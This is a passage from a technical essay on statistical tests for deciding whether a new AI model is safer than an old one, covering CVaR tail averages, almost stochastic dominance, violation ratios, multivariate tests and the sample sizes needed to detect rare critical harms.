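| Worst 0.2% | 3.50 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

B has the best CVaR95 of the four models. Critical harms make up only a small part of its worst 5%, so reductions in milder harms outweigh them, as they do in the mean. B's tail average is higher than the old model's only when the tail covers less than the worst 0.7%. A single tail average can therefore hide the same problem as the mean, and a developer who reports one should choose a tail small enough to isolate the harms that matter most.

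### Average and tail harm in eleven models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared both measures for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models acted as judges and rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues combined the four ratings, h₁ to h₄, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

L = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

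L is 0 for an answer with no detected harm and becomes very large when any rating approaches 1. CVaR95 is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts for each model.

| Model | Mean (95% interval) | CVaR95 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387–0.516) | 3.782 (3.301–4.247) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402–0.524) | 3.499 (3.152–3.831) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lower mean, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lower tail average. If both differences were real, neither model would dominate the other at first or second order. But the two models' intervals overlap for both measures, so the data may not support this conclusion.

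Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, because all the models answered the same prompts. Abhishek and colleagues therefore resampled whole prompts and calculated an interval for the difference in CVaR95 between each pair of models. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs, but they do not give the interval for this pair. Judging from the intervals in the table, the tail difference of 0.283 would be about one standard error if the two estimates were independent. It would be significant only if their errors had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The difference in means is about a third of a standard error.

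This is also the only one of the 55 pairs that the two measures rank in opposite orders. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but their results contain no such pair. In every pair whose tail averages differ more than twofold, the means differ at least 2.8-fold. The mean predicted the tail average well on these prompts, but a tail of 45 prompts is too small to tell us much about harms as rare as B's.

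The size of the tail difference depends on the scale. When Abhishek and colleagues averaged the combined rating before taking the logarithm, the two models' CVaR95 values were 0.965 and 0.962. The logarithm greatly increases the distance between very bad answers and slightly worse ones. That may be a reasonable judgement about harm, but it is not established by the ratings, which Abhishek and colleagues describe as ordinal. They also took only one answer per prompt, and two of the judges were among the 11 models.

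### Dominance as a training objective

A developer can also use dominance to train the new model. In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, the evaluator compares the quantiles of the trained model's harm scores with those of a reference model, and adds up the gaps wherever the trained model is better:

favourable gap = ∫ w(q) × max[Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0] dq.

Q(q) is the q-quantile of a model's harm score, and w(q) is the weight on that quantile. The favourable gap is the weighted sum of the differences between the two models' quantiles where the trained model is better, and the unfavourable gap is the same sum where it is worse. The favourable gap minus the unfavourable gap is the reduction in the weighted average of the quantiles. With equal weights, this is the reduction in mean harm. With all the weight spread evenly over the worst 5%, it is the reduction in CVaR95, the mean harm within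 that 5%.

The training rule requires the favourable gap to reach a set size but does not directly limit the unfavourable one. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule guarantees the promised reduction in risk only if the unfavourable gap is zero. With equal weights, B has a favourable gap of 0.064 and A only 0.0365, so the rule would favour B despite its extra critical harms. Putting more weight on the tail would make the rule less likely to favour B.

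In experiments with a small language model, Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with the usual one, which caps expected harm. The version that weighted the tail reduced the tail average by 56.6 units more than the usual method, but its mean harm was 12.5 units higher. The two figures are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared, but their signs show that neither model dominated the other. The same automatic scorer guided the training and measured these results. On a separate set of adversarial prompts with a different judge, the tail-weighted model gave the less harmful answer 28.6% of the time and the more harmful one 24.9% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

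## Tests that tolerate a small violation

First-order dominance fails whenever two harm curves cross, however slightly. Suppose a new model never causes moderate, serious or critical harm but raises the rate of any harm from 10% to 10.001%. It doesn't dominate the old model, although nearly everyone would prefer it. Economists say such a model almost dominates, because the violation makes up only a tiny share of the total difference between the two models. Leshno and Levy introduced the idea in *Preferred by “All” and Preferred by “Most” Decision Makers* (2002). The title refers to decision makers with increasing preferences, all of whom prefer an option that dominates and most of whom prefer one that almost dominates.

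### Measuring the violation

Leshno and Levy compared areas between the two curves:

violation ratio = (area where the new model's curve is above the old one's) / (total area between the curves).

The ratio is 0 if the new model dominates and 1 if the old model does. When severity levels are one unit apart, each area is a sum of gaps between the curves. New B's curve is above the old model's only at level 4, by 0.001. It is lower by 0.040, 0.020 and 0.004 at the other levels, so its ratio is 0.001/0.065, or about 1.5%.

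| New model | Area where it is worse | Total area | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0365 | 0% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.0650 | 1.5% |
| C | 0.010 | 0.0245 | 41% |

At a tolerance of 5%, new model B almost dominates the old model even though it produces twice as many critical harms. New model C produces half as many critical harms as the old model but fails the test by a wide margin because it causes more minor harms.

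Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, show that the ratio depends only on the two means and the total area:

violation ratio = ½ × [1 − (old mean − new mean) / total area].

For B this is ½ × (1 − 0.063/0.065), or 1.5% again. By this formula, the ratio is below 50% exactly when the new model has the lower mean. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 50% therefore moves the test from strict dominance to a simple comparison of averages.

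To build a statistical test, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, replaced the areas with squared differences between quantiles:

squared violation ratio = ∫ max[Q_new(q) − Q_old(q), 0]² dq / ∫ [Q_new(q) − Q_old(q)]² dq,

where Q(q) is again the q-quantile of a model's harm score. Squaring gives more weight to places where the quantiles are far apart. In the invented example, the old model's quantiles never differ from a new model's by more than one level, so squaring changes nothing and B's ratio is still 1.5%.

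An earlier measure, which they developed with Álvarez-Esteban, is the smallest share of each model's outputs that the evaluator would have to discard for the new model to dominate. That share is 0.1% for B and 1% for C. By all three measures, B is closer to dominance than C.

### Which evaluators a tolerance leaves out

The area ratio does guarantee something about expected damage. Let V be the area where the new model is worse and F the area where it is better. In the least favourable case, each unit of V counts as much as the largest step in the damage function and each unit of F counts as little as the smallest. Even then, expected damage does not rise if

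largest step / smallest step ≤ F/V = (1 − ratio) / ratio.

For B the limit is 0.064/0.001 = 64, the same as in the earlier calculation of B's expected damage.

A tolerance of 5% guarantees lower expected damage only for people who think the largest increase in damage from one harm level to the next is at most 19 times the smallest. Someone who thinks that going from serious to critical harm is 20 times as bad as going from no harm to minor harm doesn't get this guarantee. On the tenfold damage scale, the largest step is 900 times the smallest, so the tolerance would have to be at most 1/901, or about 0.1%, to guarantee lower expected damage.

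Leshno and Levy treat the excluded preferences as extreme. That may be reasonable for investors who would turn down a large gain to avoid losing a cent. For AI harms, however, the excluded preferences include those of the people who care most about catastrophes, which are hard to call pathological.

Economists have tried to estimate the tolerance from people's behaviour. Huang and colleagues, for example, used insurance deductibles, according to Baíllo and colleagues. But how people insure their own property is weak evidence of how much extra critical harm a developer may impose on others.

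### Testing whether the ratio is small enough

The null hypothesis is that the true violation ratio is at or above the tolerance, and rejecting it establishes almost dominance. In the test that del Barrio and colleagues propose, the evaluator rejects the null at the 5% level if

estimated ratio + 1.645 × standard error < tolerance.

The left side is an upper confidence limit for the true ratio. If each model produces 10,000 independent outputs and the observed frequencies match the true probabilities, the area ratio for B has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The upper limit is then 3.0%, so B passes because this is below 5%. B would pass even with 3,000 outputs per model, with an upper limit of about 4.2%. But that result would be based on only six critical harms from B and three from the old model, and a normal approximation is rough with so few cases.

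New A dominates the old model, but 10,000 outputs were too few for the minimum t test to show this over the whole scale. Tolerating a small violation reduces the data needed, largely because the test no longer has to establish much about critical harm.

The theory behind the squared ratio requires scores with a bounded range and no gaps. The bound matters because extreme losses can break both strict dominance and almost dominance, even when they are too rare to appear in a sample. If one output in a billion caused a loss of a billion units, the area of violation would grow by 1, which is 15 times the total area between B's curve and the old model's. When losses have no upper limit, a tolerance makes the claim testable only if the evaluator assumes that extreme losses are rare enough.

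Del Barrio and colleagues checked the test on simulated pairs of normal distributions with a true ratio of 1%, using a tolerance of 5%. When one distribution's standard deviation was 1.5 times the other's, the test established almost dominance 93% of the time with 1,000 observations from each. When the standard deviations differed by only 10%, it did so 10% of the time with 1,000 observations and 49% of the time with 5,000. The second pair's means had to be much closer to keep the ratio at 1%, and the ratio is hard to estimate when the distributions differ little.

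When the true ratio was exactly 5%, the test should have passed at most 5% of the time. When one distribution's standard deviation was twice the other's, the test passed 14% of the time with 100 observations, 10% with 1,000 and 7% with 5,000.

### Bootstrap versions

Baíllo and colleagues found that the normal approximation is accurate only in very large samples, so they use the bootstrap. They resample each model's outputs 2,000 times and compute the area ratio each time. The upper limit is the value that 95% of these ratios fall below. If this limit is below the tolerance, the evaluator concludes that the new model almost dominates.

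With 10,000 outputs per model, the upper limit for A is about 0.3%. A passes easily at a 5% tolerance, but so does B.

The first-order version of this test suits harm scores because it doesn't require a smooth distribution, so it works even when a large share of scores are zero. It does require very large scores to be rare, a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, but any scale with a maximum score meets it. Baíllo and colleagues assume independent samples for simplicity and note that similar results hold for matched pairs.

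The simple bootstrap also fails if the two true curves coincide over a stretch of the scale. On a five-point scale, this happens whenever the models have exactly the same rate at some level. The evaluator needs a second version of the test for this case, which treats gaps below a chosen threshold as ties, as in the contact-set method. The evaluator must also choose the tolerance before running this version.

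One application of such a test compares men's and women's hourly wages in Spain. Among full-time workers aged 20 to 29, men's wages were higher over most of the distribution, but the curves crossed twice. The estimated violation ratio was 0.07%. With 6,100 women and 9,249 men, the 95% upper limit was 4.7%, just low enough to conclude that men's wages almost dominated women's at a 5% tolerance. The gap between the estimate and the limit shows why an evaluator shouldn't compare the estimate alone with the tolerance.

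In simulations with samples of up to 50,000, the test also needed more data to reach its intended false-alarm rate when the curves crossed in a sparse upper tail, as B's curve and the old model's do.

Song and Sun (2025) extend this work in *Almost dominance* with a bootstrap for similar measures of violation. Their main results are for Lorenz curves, which show how evenly income is shared in a population, but they also apply them to stochastic dominance. The method handles independent or matched samples, but the Lorenz results assume smooth distributions, and a harm distribution with 90% zeros is not smooth.

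Bae, Linton and Whang (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Almost Stochastic Dominance*, warn that standard approximations can be unreliable near the boundary between dominance and nondominance. They propose a test that remains valid there, and in their simulations it had an accurate false-alarm rate and more power than existing methods. A carefully improved model may well be near that boundary, barely differing from the old model at a few severity levels.

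### Ranking language models by violation ratio

Ulmer and colleagues turned the first-order test into software for comparing neural networks. Nitsure and colleagues later applied almost dominance to language models on a larger scale. They compared how well 12 models followed instructions, using 5,000 test examples and eight automatic metrics. For each metric, they replaced every output's value with its percentile among the outputs of all 12 models. They then combined each output's eight percentiles into one score with a weighted geometric mean.

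They also defined a second-order violation ratio, which replaces each quantile with the running total of the quantiles from the worst output upwards and then compares squared differences as before. For B, this ratio is about one in a million. B's total is higher than the old model's only within the worst 0.7% of outputs. Beyond the worst 10%, neither model causes any harm, but the totals still differ by the gap between the means, which favours B. The squared gap over that remaining 90% makes up nearly all of the denominator. Baíllo and colleagues' second-order ratio, which compares expected excesses at each threshold, gives 1.1% for B. A tolerance of 5% therefore allows very different violations under the two definitions.

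Choosing one tolerance that gives a consistent ranking of 12 models is difficult, so Nitsure and colleagues introduced a relative test. For each model, they average its violation ratios against all the others, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. Applied to the four invented models, the first-order version gives this ranking:

| Rank | Model | Average violation ratio | Mean harm score | Critical harms per million outputs |
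|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New B | 3% | 0.0880 | 2,000 |
| 2 | New A | 32% | 0.1145 | 500 |
| 3 | New C | 79% | 0.1465 | 500 |
| 4 | Old | 86% | 0.1510 | 1,000 |

The ranking puts the model with the most critical harms first and matches the order of the mean scores. With only two models, the relative test is equivalent to a tolerance of 50%, because the two ratios always add up to 1. For the area ratio, this is the same as comparing means. The squared ratio can give a different answer when quantiles are far apart, but it doesn't here because the four models' quantiles never differ by more than one level. A developer who reports that a new model "dominates" under this test may have shown little more than that its average score is lower.

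On the instruction-following data, the second-order ranking had a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75 with a ranking based on ChatGPT's scores, which stood in for human judgement. Mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often one model beats the others, agreed less well with the ChatGPT ranking. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the dominance rankings, because it produced the largest number of very poor outputs.

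The toxicity comparison used five models released in 2023. Each model completed about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 non-toxic ones, ten times each. An automatic classifier rated the completions for six properties, including insults, profanity and threats. The table shows the models' ranks on all prompts together, where 1 is the least toxic.

| Text that the classifier rated | MPT-30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Falcon-40B | Llama 2 70B |
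|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt and completion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The first- and second-order tests ranked the models in the same order. Within the Llama family, larger models were more toxic. Falcon-40B's rank depended on whether the classifier's input included the prompt. The ranking also depended on the mix of prompts. When the classifier rated only completions, MPT-30B ranked first on toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B ranked first on the others. The theory assumes independent scores, but the 200,000 completions per model include ten for each prompt, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

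Nitsure and colleagues assume that each score has a bounded range and a smooth density, so its probability is spread continuously over the scale. This is plausible for the classifier's continuous ratings, but it fails for a harm scale on which 90% of outputs score exactly 0, because a distribution with that much probability at one value has no density. Nitsure and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works for a version of the test based on cumulative probabilities, but leave the quantile version to future work. Baíllo and colleagues' first-order test is therefore safer for harm scores with many zeros.

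### Several kinds of harm at once

Combining different harms into a single score can hide an increase in one of them. Suppose 4% of the old model's outputs leak private data and another 1% give dangerous medical advice, while the new model's rates are 1% and 2%. If the score only records whether an output is harmful, the overall rate of harmful outputs falls from 5% to 3% and the new model dominates, even though its rate of dangerous advice has doubled.

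A geometric mean of percentiles can hide bad outputs too. Suppose an output is in the bottom 0.1% for threats but at the 90th percentile on the other five toxicity measures (higher is better). With equal weights, it gets the same combined score as an output at the 29th percentile on all six. A new model could therefore produce more serious threats and offset them with slightly better scores on the other measures. This does not appear to have affected the published toxicity ranking, since Nitsure and colleagues got the same order when they ranked the models on each measure separately and then combined the ranks.

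Even testing each kind of harm separately can miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose 2% of the old model's outputs reveal a stranger's name and another 2% reveal an address, but never both. The new model reveals both in 2% of outputs and neither in the rest. The rates for names and addresses haven't changed, so separate tests find no difference, but the new model tells people where a named person lives.

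Multivariate dominance avoids both problems by treating each output's harm scores as a list. The new model dominates if we can match its outputs with the old model's so that, in every pair, the new output is no worse on any kind of harm. In the last example, no such matching is possible because the old model has no outputs that reveal both a name and an address.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) turns this definition into a violation ratio. Optimal transport matches two distributions so that the total penalty across matched pairs is as small as possible. Here each pair has one output from each model, and it adds a penalty only if the new model's output is worse on at least one kind of harm. The smallest total is therefore zero if the new model dominates. Dividing it by a total that penalizes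 differences in both directions gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

Exact optimal transport needs a great deal of data because its error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of outputs and d the number of harm types. With six types, halving the error could take 2⁶ = 64 times as many outputs. Rioux and colleagues therefore use entropic regularisation, which adds a penalty that makes the matching more diffuse. Halving the error then takes about four times as many outputs, whatever the number of harm types, and the calculation is much faster. They also prove that the bootstrap works if extreme scores are rare, even if the density isn't smooth. However, the penalised ratio only approximates the exact one and can be above zero even when the new model dominates.

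This ratio adds up the costs of all harms, so a reduction in one kind can still offset an increase in another. Suppose the new model doubles dangerous advice from 1% to 2% and cuts data leaks from 20% to 1%. If every harm has a cost of 1, the ratio before regularisation is 0.01/0.20 = 5%. A multivariate test guards against an increase in each kind of harm only when the tolerance is close to zero. Two papers from July 2026, Müller and Wiesel's *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* and *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, also use optimal transport to relax dominance.

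*Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (Perez, 2018) gives a test that tolerates no violation. It extends Barrett and Donald's pooled bootstrap to two scores per output and allows many ties. It has separate versions for people who think two harms together are worse than the sum of the two and those who think they are less bad. Its null hypothesis is dominance, so it can only reveal an increase in harm.

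### Setting a tolerance for harm

It makes sense to allow some tolerance because exact dominance is rarely provable, and never over the whole range of a continuous scale. A rule that requires such proof would block nearly every release, including those that would make users safer. It would also treat a rise in minor harm from 10% to 10.001% as seriously as a doubling of critical harm.

The violation ratio is a poor way to provide this tolerance, though, because it measures the violation relative to the improvement elsewhere. The more a developer reduces minor harm, the more extra critical harm the rule allows. B's improvements at levels 1 to 3 are large enough that its rate of critical harm could rise to 0.44%, more than four times the old model's rate, before the ratio exceeded 5%. Yet if a new model matched the old one except for one extra critical harm in a billion outputs, its ratio would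 be 100%, and the rule would reject it for a trivial violation.

One remedy is to weight each gap by the damage its step on the scale represents. On the tenfold damage scale, the weights are 1, 9, 90 and 900.

| New model | Ratio with equal steps | Ratio on the tenfold scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1.5% | 61% |
| C | 41% | 1.1% |

The verdicts on B and C are reversed. Unlike first-order dominance, almost dominance depends on the distances between levels, so the developer has to justify those distances as well as the tolerance.

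Weighting also removes much of the reduction in the data needed. With 10,000 outputs per model, the 95% upper limit on A's weighted ratio is above 15%, because one extra critical harm in a bootstrap sample is enough to raise the ratio that high. A would fail at a 5% tolerance even though it dominates the old model.

The other remedy is to keep the ratio for the whole scale and set a separate limit on the worst category. Suppose a regulator requires a violation ratio below 5% and allows critical harm to rise by no more than 5 per 10,000 outputs. The new model must pass both tests at the 5% significance level. With 10,000 outputs per model, the upper confidence limits given earlier for the increase in critical harm were about 1.4 per 10,000 for A and 19 for B, so A passes and B fails despite its low ratio.

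A limit of this kind is easier to explain than a weighted ratio, because the regulator states directly how much extra critical harm is acceptable. If the scale has only a few levels, the regulator could set a margin for each one, and the violation ratio would add little. The ratio is more useful on a continuous scale, such as money lost, which has no natural levels. The regulator would still need a separate limit on losses above some stated amount.

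## How many samples a release decision needs

Before testing, an evaluator can calculate how many outputs are needed to support a claim of dominance. The number depends on how often the old model causes harm, how much safer the new model is, and what risk of error the developer and regulator accept. Testing New A requires tens of thousands of outputs from each model, mainly because critical harm is rare.

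### From error rates to a sample size

Let p₁ be the probability that an output from the old model reaches a given severity level, and p₂ the same probability for the new model. With n independent outputs from each model, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(V/n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

In a one-sided 5% test, the observed gap must exceed 1.645 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.842 standard errors, because a standard normal variable is below 0.842 80% of the time. In general,

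p₁ − p₂ = (z₁₋α + z_power) × √(V/n),

where α is the significance level. Solving for n gives

n per model = (z₁₋α + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a 5% test with 80% power, the first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18.

| Severity level | Old model's rate | New A's rate | Outputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 10% | 8% | 2,500 |
| 2 (moderate) | 4% | 2.8% | 2,800 |
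| 3 (serious) | 1% | 0.6% | 6,100 |
| 4 (critical) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 37,000 |

The minimum t test requires every level to pass, so the level that needs the most outputs determines the sample size. With 37,000 outputs, levels 1 to 3 are almost certain to pass, and the chance of passing at all four levels is about 80%. A claim restricted to levels 1 to 3 needs only about 6,500 outputs. That is slightly more than the 6,100 in the table because, with 6,100 outputs, levels 1 and 2 would each fail one or two times in a hundred.

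Textbooks often give a slightly different formula. The one in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, uses a two-sided test and averages the two rates to calculate the variance under the null hypothesis. The averaging makes almost no difference here, but a two-sided test needs about 27% more outputs. Kaur calculated that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. These figures agree with the formula above.

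The significance level protects the public by limiting the chance that a model with no real improvement passes. Power matters more to the developer, because at 80% power a model as good as A still fails one time in five. Raising power to 90% takes 51,000 outputs per model, and raising it to 95% takes 65,000. Keeping power at 80% but lowering the significance level to 1% takes 60,000.

### Rare harms and small improvements

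When harm is rare and the new model halves the old model's harm rate p, V is close to 1.5p and the squared gap is 0.25p², so n is about 6.18 × 1.5p/(0.25p²) = 37/p. If p is ten times lower, the test needs ten times as many samples.

| True reduction in harm | Outputs per model | Old rate 1 in 1,000 | Old rate 1 in 10,000 | Old rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 14/p | 14,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
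| Half | 37/p | 37,000 | 370,000 | 3.7 million |
| A fifth | 278/p | 278,000 | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| A tenth | 1,175/p | 1.2 million | 12 million | 117 million |

The number of outputs needed depends even more on the size of the improvement than on the rate of critical harm. Reducing critical harm by a fifth would be worthwhile, but showing that reduction takes seven or eight times as many outputs as showing a halving.

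An increase is easier to detect than a reduction of the same proportion, because it produces more harms to count. With 18,500 outputs per model, a test at level 4 alone has an 80% chance of detecting New B's doubling of critical harm. A test for a violation at any of the four levels needs about 28,000. A study large enough to establish A's dominance would therefore also be large enough to detect an increase like B's.

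The developer doesn't know either model's harm rate before testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot study and adding a margin. The margin has to be wide for critical harm. A pilot with 10 critical harms in 10,000 outputs is compatible with true rates from 0.05% to 0.18%, so detecting a halving of the rate could take from about 20,000 to 75,000 outputs per model.

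The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of harms instead of the number of outputs, as drug trials do when they run until a set number of patients have died. The evaluator generates equal numbers of outputs from both models until they have produced 60 critical harms between them. If at least 37 came from the old model, the new model is a statistically significant improvement in an exact 5% test. A new model with half the old one's critical harm rate passes about 83% of the time, whatever the old model's rate. The study needs about 40,000 outputs per model if the rates match those of the old model and A, and more if critical harm is rarer. The evaluator also has to set a maximum number of outputs in case the 60 harms never appear.

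### Checking the formula against exact tests

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable for small counts. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, found the textbook formula inaccurate at the sample sizes it prescribed. The paper recommends simulating the actual test instead.

For A, the formula moderately underestimates the sample needed. With 37,000 outputs per model, the old model produces about 37 critical harms on average and A produces about 18 or 19, which gives the exact test about 77% power. Reaching 80% takes about 40,000 outputs per model. The formula is off by a similar proportion if the new model never causes critical harm. It gives 6,200 outputs per model, but the exact test requires at least five critical harms from the old model when the new one has none, and it takes 6,700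 outputs to have an 80% chance of seeing that many.

To simulate a more complicated design, the evaluator generates several thousand datasets from the assumed harm rates and runs the planned analysis on each. The share of datasets that pass is the power. If it is too low, the evaluator increases the sample size and repeats the simulation. Simulation also works for designs that have no power formula, such as a minimum t test with bootstrap critical values and several outputs per prompt.

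### Pairing, repeated prompts and judge errors

The figure of 37,000 assumes separate, independent samples and perfect scoring. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce it by cancelling shared noise, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the old model reaches the severity level and c the share on which only the new model does. For rare harms,

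n ≈ 6.18 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

If A's critical harms never occur on prompts where the old model also causes critical harm, b is 0.001, c is 0.0005, and pairing doesn't reduce n. If half of them do, n falls to about 25,000. If all of them do, it falls to 12,000, or about 13,000 with an exact test.

So much overlap requires prompts on which both models cause critical harm nearly every time. If critical harm is a small risk on every prompt, the two models' outputs will rarely both be critical on the same prompt. A developer with no data on the overlap should plan for 37,000.

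*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows what paired tests of ordinary size can detect. It looked for biases that language models don't mention and, with 766 to 2,500 pairs in its final stage, found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The smallest of these is 30 times A's improvement in critical harm, which is 0.05 points.

Clustering multiplies the number of outputs needed by the design effect. With five outputs per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the developer needs 111,000 outputs but only 22,000 prompts. This can be worthwhile when prompts are hard to obtain and outputs are easy to generate. In an example from Miller's paper, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites, sampling more answers to the same questions reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

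*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three outputs per prompt to classify individual prompts more reliably. Going from one output to three raised agreement with the majority verdict across 20 outputs from 92.5% to 95%. For comparing two overall rates with a fixed number of outputs, it is better to use more prompts than to sample each one repeatedly.

Prompts can form clusters too. Kaur notes that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, and A would need 126,000 outputs even with one output per prompt. Kaur also counts a whole red-teaming campaign as a single trial when the tester bases each attempt on the last, because even a hundred attempts by one expert are then not independent.

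Judge errors can raise the required sample size further. Suppose the judge catches 90% of critical harms and wrongly flags 0.2% of other outputs. It then flags 0.290% of the old model's outputs and 0.245% of A's. The gap shrinks from 0.050 to 0.045 percentage points, but the variance more than triples because most flagged outputs are false alarms. The required sample size rises from 37,000 to about 164,000 outputs per model. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of other outputs, it would rise to about 660,000.

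Most of this increase comes from the judge's false alarms. If the judge still missed 10% of critical harms but never raised a false alarm, 41,000 outputs per model would be enough. The developer can get close to that number by having people review every output the judge flags as critical. They would review about 220 outputs in total, which is much cheaper than generating and scoring another 123,000 from each model. The judge might still miss more critical harms from one model than from the other, and only a review of unflagged outputs can reveal that.

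### When no critical harm appears

If the new model's true rate of critical harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. So if a test finds no critical harms in n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If 10,000 outputs contain no critical harms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 outputs with no critical harms, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses one in a million as an example of a rate too low to detect with ordinary sampling budgets, such as ten outputs per prompt.

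To have an 80% chance of passing a test that allows no critical harms in 30,000 outputs, a model needs a true critical-harm rate below about 1 in 134,000, which is 13 times lower than the limit the test is meant to establish. If a model's true rate is only slightly below that limit, its developer should plan a larger test that allows a few critical harms.

Kaur uses a different standard, based on how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator thinks harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, and considers releasing the more harmful model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs evidence that favours the lower rate by 100 to 1. Testing 9,204 prompts and finding no harmful responses would provide it.

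But a model with the acceptable rate of 0.05% causes 4.6 harms on average in 9,204 outputs, so it would produce a clean result only about 1% of the time. A regulator who insisted on a clean result would reject nearly every such model. The calculation is useful for interpreting a clean result, but it is a poor way to choose a sample size unless the developer expects the new model's rate to be close to zero.

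The rule of three also can't show which of two models is safer. If neither model causes critical harm in 10,000 outputs, both have the same upper limit on their rate of critical harm, and the minimum t test can't establish dominance at that level of harm.

### Sample size for a noninferiority margin

If the developer only has to show that critical harm has not risen by more than a margin δ, the margin is added to the true improvement:

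n per model = (z₁₋α + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂ + δ)².

The next table assumes the old model's critical-harm rate of 10 per 10,000 outputs.

| New model's true rate | Margin | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per 10,000 (New A) | 5 per 10,000 | 9,300 |
| 5 per 10,000 (New A) | 1 per 10,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 per 10,000 (no change) | 5 per 10,000 | 49,000 |
| 10 per 10,000 (no change) | 1 per 10,000 | 1.2 million |

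A margin of 5 per 10,000 reduces A's requirement to about 9,300 samples, a quarter of 37,000. This figure is rougher than the others because it rests on about 14 critical harms in total. With this margin, a model with up to 50% more critical harm than the old one would also count as noninferior. If the new model is no better than the old one, proving noninferiority within a narrow margin takes a very large number of samples.

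*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes a release rule. The developer divides the evaluation into slices, such as languages or customer groups, and sets a margin for each. The new model replaces the old one only if the developer shows that it is noninferior on every slice.

Zhang and colleagues' general formula guarantees the stated error rates without a normal approximation, assuming only that scores have a limited range. For A with a margin of 5 per 10,000 at level 4, it gives a sample size of 18 million outputs instead of 9,300. The number is so large because the formula allows for scores that vary as much as their range permits, while scores for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs vary very little. They mention exact tests and methods that use the actual variance as alternatives, and one of these is essential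 for rare harms.

In tests on real models that recognise handwritten digits, a developer following the rule would have kept the old model in every run because the samples were too small, even in an experiment where average accuracy improved. With too little data, a strict release rule blocks good models as well as bad ones.

### Several kinds of harm

A developer may need to show an improvement on several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, privacy breaches and dangerous medical advice. If six independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that all six succeed is 26% (0.8⁶). For an 80% chance overall, each test needs 96.3% power (0.8^(1/6)), which nearly doubles the sample size it requires.

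| Kinds of harm | Chance that all pass with 37,000 outputs per model | Outputs per model for 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 37,000 |
| 2 | 64% | 50,000 |
| 6 | 26% | 71,000 |
| 12 | 7% | 84,000 |

The table assumes that each kind of harm is as rare as critical harm in the example and that the new model halves the rate of each. If the developer can score the same outputs for all six kinds, 71,000 outputs per model are enough. If each kind needs its own prompts, the total is 425,000 per model. Tests on the same outputs may tend to pass or fail together, which would raise the chance that all of them pass.

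Each test can keep its 5% significance level as long as all of them have to pass. But if the developer plans to announce an improvement on whichever kinds of harm pass, six tests give six chances of a false claim. The simplest correction is to test each at 5%/6, or 0.83%. The developer then needs 63,000 outputs per model for an 80% chance of passing the test on any given kind of harm.

Applying the same correction to a search for increases in harm makes a bad model easier to release. Zhang and colleagues simulated a new model that slightly exceeded its margin on one slice, with 512 observations per slice. A rule that releases a model unless a test finds a significant increase released this one 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% with 32, because correcting for 32 tests made each increase harder to detect. The noninferiority rule released it less than 3% of the time in both cases. The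 first rule would block a more harmful model more often.

### Looking at the results early

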